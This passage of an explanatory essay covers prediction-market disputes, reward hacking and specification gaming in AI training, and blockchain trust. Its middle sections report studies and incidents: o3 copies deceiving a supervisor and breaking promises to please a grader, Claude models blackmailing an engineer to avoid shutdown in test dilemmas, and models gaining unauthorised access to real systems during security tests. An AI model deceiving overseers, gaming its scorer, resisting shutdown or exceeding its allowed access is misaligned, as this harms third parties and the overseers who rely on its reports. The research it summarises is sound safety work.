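The procedure would also need a way to handle changing answers. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on only 64% of the disputed bets, and nodes that each ran such a model could not agree on a result. Somebody would have to run the model elsewhere and report its answer, which would make that person an oracle. Even if a model gave the same answer every time, that answer might depend on a choice that the written rule doesn't specify.

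### Would better drafting be enough?

In hindsight, each of the three disputes looks easy to avoid. A few more words in the Strategy rule could have settled whether a sale counts regardless of when the company discloses it. The Zelenskyy rule could have required a matching jacket and trousers, or named a newspaper whose description would decide the outcome. The Iran rule could have specified whether an agreement counts if it leaves a final deal for later, and whether an announcement can replace a signature.

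Polymarket can write such rules, as it did for another contract on whether the US and Iran would physically sign their deal by 30 June. In the text that Struct reproduces, electronic signatures do not qualify, but somebody who has signed electronically may still sign on paper. Both countries' authorised representatives must sign either the same document or separate ones that accept the same agreement, "regardless of minor or translated differences". Such wording would have prevented most of the argument about what happened on 15 June.

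The rule still leaves room for new arguments. If Iran's version had included an extra sentence about sanctions, somebody would have had to decide whether the difference was minor. The rule also allows "a consensus of credible reporting" as evidence but doesn't define how many outlets make a consensus. But these gaps are much smaller than the one in "permanent peace deal", and most contracts will never run into them.

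The more serious problem is that a precise rule may depend on an event few people care about. A shipping company might bet on peace to offset the cost of moving its tankers back into the Gulf once the war ends. It cares whether ships can sail safely. A contract on physical signatures pays when two officials sign, even if there are still mines in the strait, and does not pay if the fighting stops for good without a signed agreement. The drafter can reduce disputes by choosing something easy to check, but then the contract fits its purpose less well.

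Automatic settlement has the same limits. During the Strategy dispute, an analyst quoted by The Defiant called for "deterministic settlement", meaning settlement by software without a vote, and praised a rival platform, Hyperliquid. Its validators run automated newsfeed software that settles each contract against a data source chosen in advance. That removes voters who have bet on the question. But whoever set up a contract on Strategy would still have had to choose between the date of the sale and the date of the filing. If they had thought of the difference, they would have made that choice before anyone bet, which is an advantage.

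Drafting also costs money, and most of the extra clauses would never matter. In the records that Wen and colleagues collected, users had disputed roughly one bet in 252. Standard clauses can spread the cost over many contracts, as with the insurer and the ice, and platforms can concentrate on the largest bets. Saving on drafting makes little sense for a bet as large as the 15 June contract, where a $10,000 legal review would have cost less than 0.01% of the amount traded.

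When Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which bets would be disputed, GPT-4o was right on only 40% of 1,098 bets, which is far too low to be bad luck. Reversing all its answers would have raised that to 60%, better than the best model. The rule texts or the dates must therefore contain some information about future disputes, even if GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from it. So the low scores do not quite support the paper's conclusion that wording does not play a decisive role and that disputes come mainly from conflicting reports and changing events. Perhaps drafters write their longest and most careful rules for the subjects people are most likely to fight over.

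The test also combined different kinds of dispute. More than half of UMA's votes end in "too early", and better wording can't stop someone from proposing an answer too soon. A more useful task for AI would be to invent awkward cases before trading opens. Given the title of the Strategy contract, a model could have generated the case in which the company sold on 31 May and announced it on 1 June. That case was easy to foresee because companies often announce transactions after making them. Slush under the bridge is harder to foresee, and a drafter who receives 500 such cases still has to decide how the contract should resolve each one.

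No list of cases is complete, so a contract also needs a rule for cases it doesn't list. It could pay each side 50 cents when the answer is unclear, but that gives the losing side a reason to dispute clear answers. A trader holding 100,000 contracts worth a cent each would gain $49,000 by persuading the voters that a clear case was unclear. Alternatively, the contract can name someone to decide. Kalshi's staff settle its bets using sources named in advance, and an Outcome Review Committee decides the ambiguous ones. The committee may interpret "suit" no better than UMA's voters did, but bettors know before they pay who will decide.

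## Why AI systems inherit the specification problem

The flood contract compares the water level with 4 because a programmer typed that number. Nobody types the rules that a large AI model follows. Its developers let it produce answers, score them, and adjust billions of numbers inside the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Since nobody has to write out how the model should behave, one might hope that training avoids the specification problem. The argument that it does not has four premises:

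1. Training selects a system's behaviour by some signal, such as a score or reward.
2. People choose the signal.
3. The signal stands in for a purpose that it does not fully express.
4. Stronger optimisation, meaning a more thorough search for high scores, finds the cases where the signal and the purpose part.

If these are true, a model can score very well and still not do what the people who trained it wanted, just as a verified program can meet its specification and still not do what its users need.

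Training an AI system relies on a signal that people choose. Developers often have another AI model do the scoring, but they pick that model and write its instructions. Training on the signal can also change traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation that rewarded only the quality of a model's actions. A second trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones.

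In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted the business. Making more bottles increased profit only while people were buying them. Wiener also considered a machine that learns to wage war by playing a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing national survival. Wiener wrote that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt, "we had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one people really want.

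### A scorer that is right 999 times in 1,000

Suppose the insurer uses an AI model to answer homeowners' questions about the flood policy. The model writes several drafts, and the insurer sends the one that a scoring program rates highest. The program has learned from customers' ratings which answers people like. On average, 1,000 drafts include:

- 899 vague ones, worth 2 points out of 10 to the homeowner, which the program scores at 2;
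- 100 clear and correct ones, worth 8, which it scores at 8;
- one that falsely assures the homeowner that the policy covers everything, worth 0, which it scores at 10.

| Drafts per question | Average score of the answer sent | Average worth to the homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| 5,000 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

Choosing the highest-scoring draft gives homeowners better answers up to about 40 drafts, but beyond that the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. One draft in 1,000 contains the false assurance, and any draft that does scores higher than all the honest ones. The chance of getting at least one such draft among n is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 1% for ten drafts and 63% for 1,000. The insurer would struggle to find the fault by testing the program, because a check of 40 random drafts would miss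 it 96% of the time. Training can have the same effect, since it makes the highest-scoring answers more common.

More selection does not always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that marks every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Underrating one excellent draft in 1,000 would also do little damage, because the insurer would send another good one. The argument therefore holds only if the signal overrates something bad that the search can reach. This is likely, but not certain, when the purpose is complicated.

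*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured a real case in a model trained on legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 scorings, the training signal's average score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a separate measure of correctness stayed near zero. The signal rewarded surface features of the text, and the model's outputs grew during training until they reached the length limit. This was worse than the insurer's case, where the score tracked the goal at first.

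A better scorer delays the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes scorers trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers. More comparisons raised the peak quality that answers reached, but under the best-fitting formula, each tenfold increase added less than the one before. Developers can also retrain the scorer on fresh human feedback, but the gains shrink with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

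### What designers want, build and get

The insurer wanted helpful answers, built a scoring program and got false assurances. AI researchers call these three stages the ideal, design and revealed specifications, a scheme that *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) credits to Ortega and Maini (2018). Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain it with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants: the mug arrives on time and nothing is broken. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping away from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

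Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a program rewarded for points in a boat-racing game went in circles hitting the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

The design specification can also consist of examples. Amazon wanted a program to find strong job candidates, and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. According to Rudner and Toner, the program learned to rate résumés lower if they contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and engineers discovered this only after several months.

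Even a correct reward signal does not guarantee the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, training did not distinguish between looking for coins and running right, and the program learned to run right. DeepMind (2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation.

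*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against blaming the objective for every failure, since the cause may lie in what the system learned or how it carried out the task. It adds that a difference between the specified goal and the human one does not by itself show a dangerous defect. A robot whose objective omits the colour of a mug will probably do no harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise separates research on specifying the desired behaviour from research on building a system that meets the specification.

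### The vase in the robot's path

An AI system's reward can be incomplete, like the flood policy that didn't mention slush. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare AI rewards with incomplete contracts and find that both are incomplete for many of the same reasons. These include limited foresight, cost, and the fact that some things that matter are too hard to measure or describe. They conclude that errors in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

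Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, taken from earlier work on AI accidents, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, a vase stands in its path. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around it. They explain that the worker's contract also includes implied terms, which courts and customs supply. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

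Adding a penalty for broken vases would not be enough, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. Nobody cares about it if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, unless the vase is sacred to those people, in which case they may care very much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI that can work out what the people around it expect, as the worker does, rather than a robot with one community's values built in.

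Another, simpler remedy from the economics of contracts is to reward measurable results less strongly. Paying teachers according to test scores encourages them to neglect skills that tests measure badly, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, the insurer could stop at 40 drafts and accept a lower score in exchange for better answers. But it would need some other way to judge the answers to know that 40 was the right number.

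### Understanding a purpose and acting on it

The main objection to the inheritance argument is that people should not need an exact specification if a model understands what they mean. The robot in the example has no information about vases, but today's language models can explain why a worker should walk around one. On this view, the insurer could ask for answers that help homeowners, and the model would recognize that false assurances do not help them.

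The objection is right that the model understands what people want, but the model also has to act on that understanding, and training can reward it for doing something else. Similarly, an insurance salesman may understand exactly what a customer needs and still sell them a useless policy.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, looked for this difference in OpenAI's o3. It is hard to see in ordinary use because a model that follows its developers behaves the same as one that follows its grader (the process that scores its answers) as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' wishes. They took copies of o3 saved early and late in a training run without safety training, and trained each further on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one version of the documents,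 the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the two were swapped.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. It did so in these shares of cases:

| Copy of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
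|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy had broken the promise about as often before it received any documents, so the large change came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty. After learning that keeping the promise would score well, it mostly kept it. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the model recalled that leadership treated broken commitments as failures, so it evidently had the information about what its developers wanted. It predicted that the grader would check only whether the tests passed, described its own plan as deception, and then made the promise and broke it.

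If the late copy had simply absorbed the documents better, conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, should also have affected it more. In a larger set of experiments on neutral coding style choices, the effects of those conflicts changed little during training, while the tendency to side with the grader grew. This growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests and uncertain on the other two. A second honesty test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result to the one about broken promises.

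These copies were unfinished and lacked safety training. The experiment shows that training for capability alone can teach a model to follow its grader even when it can identify what people want. It does not rule out that safety training could prevent this.

### Better test scores and better behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the other side. The team, at Anthropic, wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%.

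However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. It raised the score without much change in what the score was supposed to measure, which made the test less useful for finding problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

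Training worked better with examples in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice, rather than the AI facing the dilemma itself. These examples had 1/28 as much text as the largest set of test-like cases, but produced the same improvement on the test and the best overall result in a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues think they taught the model why some actions are better than others. If so, the objection is partly right, because a model can apply principles to cases that nobody listed.

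People still had to supply the principles. Anthropic has written a document, called a constitution, that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Claude rewrote the answers in the advice examples to fit that document. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of the test cases, close to the original 22%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical examples of good behaviour could adopt different values, depending on which written statement of values they had been trained on beforehand. The examples fitted more than one goal, as did the levels with the coin on the right.

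Understanding can therefore replace many detailed rules, but developers still need a signal that rewards the model for acting on that understanding and a way to check the result. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a scorer that rewards cheating. Understanding also doesn't settle whose purpose the model should serve. If the homeowner wants slush to count as water and the insurer doesn't, a model that understands both perfectly still needs a basis for choosing between them.

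### When the instructions are false

A ledger accepts any number it receives unless someone has programmed a check. An AI model that reads "4.3 metres" can detect that this conflicts with another gauge's reading of 2.1 metres and the lack of rain, and request an explanation, even if nobody planned for that case. This is an advantage over a smart contract, but only if the model looks for such evidence and acts on it.

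In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access. This statement worked like a precondition, but it was false because a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

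The models had plenty of evidence of the mistake. Anthropic took the results that one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had received during its test and showed them one at a time to other copies of the same model. These copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the test, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of cases. It usually described the results as part of the simulation, and otherwise did not address whether they were real.

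The contrast between 79% and 1% is somewhat exaggerated, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result was real but did not ask the original model. The copies also had neither the false instructions nor the record of the original model's earlier actions, so the comparison cannot show which of these distorted the original model's judgement.

Other experiments suggest that the model's own earlier actions were part of the cause. Anthropic restarted the test from various points and inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier.

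At one point in the test, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful action about as often as before. Telling the model explicitly that the system was live on the public internet stopped the planned action, though in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated system to carry it out on.

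Anthropic at first accepted the models' written reasoning as evidence that they believed they were in a simulation. It now considers that reasoning biased towards continuing the task, and regrets making such strong claims about what the models believed. Another model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a copy of the internet. It eventually recognised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran that part of the test, the model usually carried on.

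The people who set up the tests also made the mistakes of leaving the connection open and not listing in their instructions which systems the models were allowed to approach. Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

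## How much trust in institutions computing can replace

The AI models in Anthropic's security tests went wrong partly because the people who set up the tests had told them something false. Blockchains attracted attention because their supporters promised to end at least one kind of dependence on other people, ordinary users' reliance on banks, registries and courts. Whether blockchains can do this depends a good deal on what "trust" means.

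### Trust, reliance and confidence

To rely on something is to act in a way that will turn out badly if it fails, as someone does who goes to sleep before an early flight with only an alarm clock to wake them. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, treat trust more narrowly, as choosing to rely on another person or an organisation while knowing that the other could let you down. Confidence is an expectation, built on experience or evidence, that a system will work as it usually does.

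*How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (de Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2025) illustrates the difference between trust and confidence with two examples. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter trust her, because they have thought about her character and decided to take the risk. Most airline passengers have confidence instead. They do not understand the plane, but they know that planes rarely crash, and they board without weighing the alternatives. If the babysitter lets the parents down, they partly blame themselves for choosing her, whereas passengers who are let down blame the airline.

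Confidence in a system usually depends on trust in people, such as engineers and safety regulators. De Filippi and colleagues call a blockchain a "confidence machine" because users can predict what it will do without knowing any of the miners. That confidence still depends on the conduct of four groups: large mining pools (miners who combine their computing power) and exchanges, the core developers, the currency's holders and users, and regulators. In September 2019, the three largest pools controlled nearly half of Bitcoin's computing power.

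The distinction between trust and confidence is weak here because it depends partly on what the user is thinking. A bank customer who has never imagined the bank failing has confidence in it, but during a bank run the same customer has to decide whether to trust it. A new technology could therefore turn trust into confidence just by hiding the risk. A safer test is whose misconduct or mistakes could hurt the user, and how badly.

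### Removed, reduced or moved

Suppose Alice owes Bob $100. Computing removes the need for trust if nothing anyone else does can cost Bob the money. It reduces the need if fewer people can cause him a loss, or if the loss they can cause is smaller. It moves the trust if a programmer or a miner can now cause a loss that a bank clerk could cause before. Enthusiasts often argue that computing reduces the need for trust, then advertise it as removing that need. Critics often show that some trust has moved and conclude that nobody has gained anything.

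Nick Szabo, who proposed smart contracts in the 1990s, gave the best-known argument for doing without intermediaries. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, objects to designers who assume that some third party is honest, because the assumption creates a security hole that somebody else has to plug. For example, a payment system that assumes an honest bank still needs protection against burglars, dishonest clerks and any official who can pressure the bank's directors. Szabo also points out that for most of history people mainly owned personal property, which did not normally depend on third parties.

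Nakamoto wanted electronic money to have the same quality, with no bank needed to check for double spending.

Smart contracts can also remove some of the need to trust people to keep their promises. If the flood contract already holds $10,000, the homeowner does not have to trust the insurer to be solvent, or to pay promptly instead of stalling until the homeowner gives up. The homeowner still depends on whoever reports the water level, but not on the insurer's or anyone else's willingness to pay.

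However, an insurer that guarantees 1,000 such policies in this way has to lock up $10 million. If one house in 50 floods, the insurer expects to pay out $200,000, and if the houses are on many different rivers, a reserve of $400,000 would almost always be enough. The other $9.6 million is locked up only so that policyholders don't have to trust the insurer.

Lending has the same problem. *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (2021), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, examines decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services that run as smart contracts. The lenders do not know the borrowers, so borrowers generally have to deposit cryptocurrency worth more than the loan. This protects the lender but does not help a family that wants to borrow $200,000 for a house, because a family with more than $200,000 to deposit would hardly need the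 loan. A bank can lend to the family because it can check their income and take them to court.

### Schneier and the replies

The best-known argument that blockchains only shift trust is the security expert Bruce Schneier's *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology* (2019). Schneier argues that users move their trust from people and institutions to cryptography, software, computers and the network. Any of these can be a single point of failure, and few users have the expertise to audit them. When one fails, "there is no recourse", and a user who forgets a password can lose everything.

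Schneier borrows a classification from Kevin Werbach's 2018 book *Blockchain and the New Architecture of Trust*, which distinguishes four arrangements:

- In peer-to-peer trust, two people come to trust each other directly.
- In leviathan trust, strangers sign a contract because a government will help to resolve their disputes.
- In intermediary trust, a company such as a credit card issuer stands between buyer and seller.
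- In distributed trust, people trust the blockchain as a whole without trusting any particular participant.

People who use the fourth arrangement rarely use it alone. Most of them reach bitcoin through a wallet and an exchange, intermediaries they choose by reputation. Research cited in Budish's *Trust at Scale* (2024) found that about 75% of Bitcoin's transaction volume since 2015 involved exchanges or similar businesses.

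Not all of this evidence supports Schneier's argument. The list of ways to lose money includes the hacking of an exchange, but an exchange that holds its customers' coins is the kind of trusted third party that Szabo warned about. Its customers could have kept their own keys. The hacks do show that most people would rather pay somebody else to guard a key than guard it themselves, even in a system built to make that unnecessary.

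BreakerMag's *Bruce Schneier Is Right About Blockchain’s Biggest Flaw* (2019) appeared the next day and defended reducing the need for trust in institutions. It accepts that every automated system depends on people, including vending machines, which tens of thousands of people repair and regulate, and somebody refunds the customer when a machine fails. It still considers the machines an advance, because most sales need no shop assistant.

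This is the best of the replies because it moves the question from whether people are involved to how often. A smart contract that needs a human decision once in 1,000 payments still saves a lot of work. The comparison with a vending machine is weaker for losses. A faulty vending machine costs a customer a dollar or two, while the fault in The DAO put more than $50 million at risk in one day. Judging whether automation is worthwhile means weighing the routine savings against the rare disaster, and neither Schneier nor BreakerMag tries to do that.

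The computer engineer Ahmed Amer largely agreed with Schneier. In *A response to Bruce Schneier*, he mainly objects to Schneier calling private blockchains, which accept entries only from authorised users, "completely uninteresting". Amer argues that large companies spend heavily on keeping many copies of their data consistent, and that a list of authorised users could include billions of people. This is a fair defence of the engineering, but somebody has to manage the list, so a private blockchain does not remove the need for trust. Schneier mentions companies that distrusted Maersk's shipping blockchain because it was not theirs.

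### Six tasks

Arguments about trust in blockchain are hard to settle because a bank or a registry does several jobs, and computing can take over some of them much better than others.

| Task | Whom people trust without a blockchain | Whom they trust with one |
|---|---|---|
| Putting payments in order | A bank | Miners or stakeholders, not to form a hostile majority |
| Preventing double spending | A bank | The same majority, mainly for recent payments |
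| Detecting alteration | The record-keeper and its auditors | Almost nobody, if the user has kept a hash |
| Reporting outside facts | Inspectors and registries | Much the same people, and whoever runs the oracle |
| Interpreting rules | Judges or a company's staff | Token holders, a platform's staff or a named arbiter |
| Correcting errors | Banks and courts | Developers, miners and users acting together, or nobody |

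Detecting alteration comes closest to removal. Someone who stored a hash last year can check today's record against it alone.

A blockchain reduces the trust needed to order payments and prevent double spending, but doesn't remove it. No single miner can control the ledger as a single bank could, but a few large ones together can. In 2013 two versions of Bitcoin's software disagreed about which blocks were valid, and the network split into two chains. According to De Filippi and colleagues, the largest pools agreed to go back to the older version and moved their computing power to its chain. In effect, they used a majority attack to repair the network, and this served users because the operators' interests happened to match theirs.

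Computing mostly shifts the trust needed for reporting facts and interpreting rules from one party to another, and the new party may be less trustworthy. An insurance company's claims adjuster is identifiable and has an employer and a regulator, while a token holder who votes on a disputed bet may be anonymous and profit from a particular answer.

Code, like a contract, cannot cover every eventuality, a limit that *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* calls "algorithm incompleteness". Every DeFi platform therefore has some central procedure for making decisions, usually a vote among holders of a special token, who often include the developers. The article calls the belief that such a platform has no centre the "decentralisation illusion".

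According to the article, proof of stake also favours large holders, because a node costs about the same to run whatever its stake. Suppose a node costs $1,000 a year and stakes earn 5% a year. Someone who stakes $10,000 loses $500 a year, while someone who stakes $1 million makes $49,000. Many blockchains also gave a large share of their first coins to insiders.

The first of these two separate arguments shows only that somebody must decide unforeseen cases, which is less than the article claims. A thousand small holders could do that just as well as five large ones. People can also leave a program alone and accept whatever it does. This is tolerable for exchanges that set prices from the ratio of two reserves, because they are simple. The conclusion that power is concentrated depends on the second argument, which is about costs and the distribution of coins, and both could change.

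Correcting errors fits none of the three claims very well. Schneier mentions that a scammer took $70,000 in bitcoin from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who had forgotten that bitcoin payments are irreversible. Wozniak did not have to trust anyone to use the power to reverse payments properly, because nobody had that power, but this also meant that nobody could correct the error. Ethereum's users did reverse the attack on The DAO, but they would not do that for a theft of $70,000.

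### The price of security without trusted parties

Even for putting payments in order, which blockchains do best, somebody has to pay for the protection. The economist Budish calculates how much in three steps.

1. Miners join as long as mining is profitable, so together they spend about as much on each block as the block pays them.
2. An attacker who wants to reverse payments has to outspend them for as long as the attack lasts.
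3. The payment for each block therefore has to be large compared with what an attacker could gain.

In Budish's main example, the attacker makes payments for an hour, waits another hour until the recipients hand over the goods, and then publishes a rival chain that leaves the payments out. The attack is cheapest with 1.43 times as much computing power as the honest miners have. It takes about 14 blocks on average and costs as much as 20 blocks of honest mining, since 1.43 × 14 is about 20. The attack is unprofitable only if miners earn at least a twentieth of the attacker's potential gain for each block.

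Bitcoin's miners have recently earned about $250,000 a block, which on this calculation deters attacks worth up to $5 million. Deterring a $1 billion attack would take $50 million a block, or $2.6 trillion a year at one block every ten minutes. Deterring a $40 billion attack would cost as much each year as the world produced in 2023. An attack may also cost less than calculated, because the attacker collects the mining rewards on the winning chain.

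Budish compares this with guarding a bank. A robber has to get past the guards, but also faces police reinforcements and prison. One police force protects many banks, and the threat of prison deters people from attempting robbery. Bitcoin has only the guards, so it needs a great many of them at all times, whatever the size of the transactions. The United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, prisons and courts, which protect much more than payments. Budish estimates that trust in American finance costs no more than 0.1% of the value of transactions.

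One could object that nobody would release $1 billion in goods after an hour. If the payments and the waiting together took a week, the annual cost of deterring a $1 billion attack would fall sharply, to about $48 billion, but the system would be slower than paying by cheque.

A better objection is that Bitcoin has moved far larger sums than $5 million for years, and nobody has carried out such an attack. Budish explains this by noting that mining chips have few other uses. If an attack destroyed confidence in bitcoin, the attacker's chips would become nearly worthless. Counting that loss makes security roughly 2,500 times cheaper, so deterring a $1 billion attack would cost about $1 billion a year. But then Bitcoin is safe because a successful attack would ruin it, which gives its users little reassurance. The prospect of ruin also would not deter someone who wanted it, for instance because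 they had bet on the price falling.

Ethereum can confiscate an attacker's stake without waiting for a collapse. According to Budish, this works against attackers who hold less than two thirds of the total stake, provided that messages between nodes never take longer than a known limit. An attacker with a larger stake can block the penalty. The last resort in Ethereum's documentation is for users to agree among themselves to abandon the attacker's chain, and Budish suspects that they would also go to court if enough money were involved.

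The argument is about what would happen if blockchains had to carry a large part of world finance with no help from the law. It undermines the idea that removing the intermediary must save money. It does not show that today's uses are uneconomic, and people who badly want to avoid banks may be willing to pay to do so.

### What institutions add

Gutmann (2019), in *Schneier in Wired*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, says that when people trust ordinary finance, they expect the bank or card company, or failing that a court or regulator, to sort things out if something goes wrong. Schneier had made the same point in a talk about two months before publishing his Wired essay. Shein (2019), in *How Blockchain Changes the Nature of Trust*, reports that Schneier called getting one's money back a key feature of trust.

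Suppose Alice pays a builder $5,000 for a new roof, and it leaks. A surveyor can inspect the roof, and a court can hold the builder liable for the damage. If the judge misunderstands the surveyor's report, a higher court can hear an appeal. The court can also order the payment reversed and take the money from the builder's account, even if the builder refuses.

A smart contract can imitate some of this. The builder could lock up a $5,000 deposit, and a named arbiter could decide who gets it, perhaps with a second tier of reviewers like the one proposed for oracle votes. That might well be quicker and cheaper than a small claims court. But if the leak ruins $60,000 of furniture and flooring, the contract can pay out only the deposit, while a court can take the builder's van, savings and future earnings. Because the court has this power, honest builders do not have to lock up $60,000 before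 every job, and most of them never go to court.

The arbiter is also a trusted third party. Choosing one in advance gives Alice and the builder more control than they would have over a judge, but if the arbiter takes a bribe, they will want a court.

### When the institution is the problem

These remedies all assume that the surveyor is honest and the judge competent. De Filippi and colleagues describe blockchains as a response to the crisis of trust that followed the financial collapse of 2008, when trusted banks failed. A blockchain should be compared with the institutions that people actually have.

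A critic of the government might live in a country where officials can tell the bank to freeze an account. The bank's power to reverse payments doesn't help the critic, because the officials control it. With Bitcoin, the critic could hold money that the bank cannot freeze and send it abroad. The critic would still have to trust the wallet software, accept large swings in price and keep the key hidden from the police. But those risks may be much smaller than the risk of a frozen account, and the critic loses little by giving up the right of appeal when the appeal would go to the same officials. Schneier's title is too strong for this case. At the end of the essay, he asks whether the abuses possible in the new system are better or worse than those in the old, and the answer could be different in this country.

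Land is harder than digital coins, because control of a key is enough to spend a coin but not to take possession of a house. With shared copies of the register, a Mexican owner could prove that a corrupt notary had changed an entry, but would still have to show the proof to somebody with the power to evict the intruder. If the police work for the intruder, the proof is of little use, at least until the government changes.

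Courts can also fail because they trust computer records too readily. Suppose a chain of shops uses an accounting program with a fault that falsely shows $5,000 missing from one branch. Head office accuses the manager of theft, and the court accepts the program's figures as proof. Keeping the accounts on a blockchain would not help, because the figure would already be wrong when it was recorded, and a blockchain's reputation for being tamper-proof might make the court even less willing to doubt it. The manager needs access to the program's fault reports, an independent expert and a judge who will listen to the expert, which are institutional improvements that software can't supply.

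The features that protect the critic also protect thieves, because if a corrupt official cannot reverse a payment, neither can an honest court. The trade-off is good for people who are more likely to face a corrupt official than to need an honest court, which probably excludes most people in countries with tolerable courts.

### Who vouches for the cryptography

Signatures and hashes seem to be the only part of a blockchain that needs no institution. De Filippi and colleagues write that mathematics does not require trust, to the extent that people can prove it works. But nobody has proved that forging one of Alice's signatures is hard. Cryptographers believe it is hard because many capable people have looked for a fast method and none has published one.

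That belief became less secure in December 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December American security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, separately told operators of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the advice the same day, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that unpublished findings at both Anthropic and OpenAI had prompted the warnings.

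NIST (2026), the agency that sets American civilian cryptography standards, published a statement on 3 December. Soghoian complains that the statement names no algorithms and gives no technical details.

Outsiders had to work from hints, so the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the new advice with the NSA's earlier recommendations. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that signatures and encryption based on 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda inferred this from official wording and calls the post hastily drafted. Bitcoin and Ethereum both sign payments using a 256-bit elliptic curve, though not one that Valsorda names. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), a list of expert commentary, also links to a *Wall Street Journal* headline about fears of a "Bitcoin Doomsday".

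If somebody could compute Alice's private key from her public one, they could sign away her coins, and every node would accept the signature as hers.

Anyone could check a published break by running the method and seeing a forged signature pass the test, without having to trust anyone. If the break is secret, the public depends on the few people who know about it, and Soghoian understands that they are sworn to secrecy. The most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as hostile. People who hold a currency designed to work without governments have therefore been reading a government agency's press releases to find out whether their money is safe.

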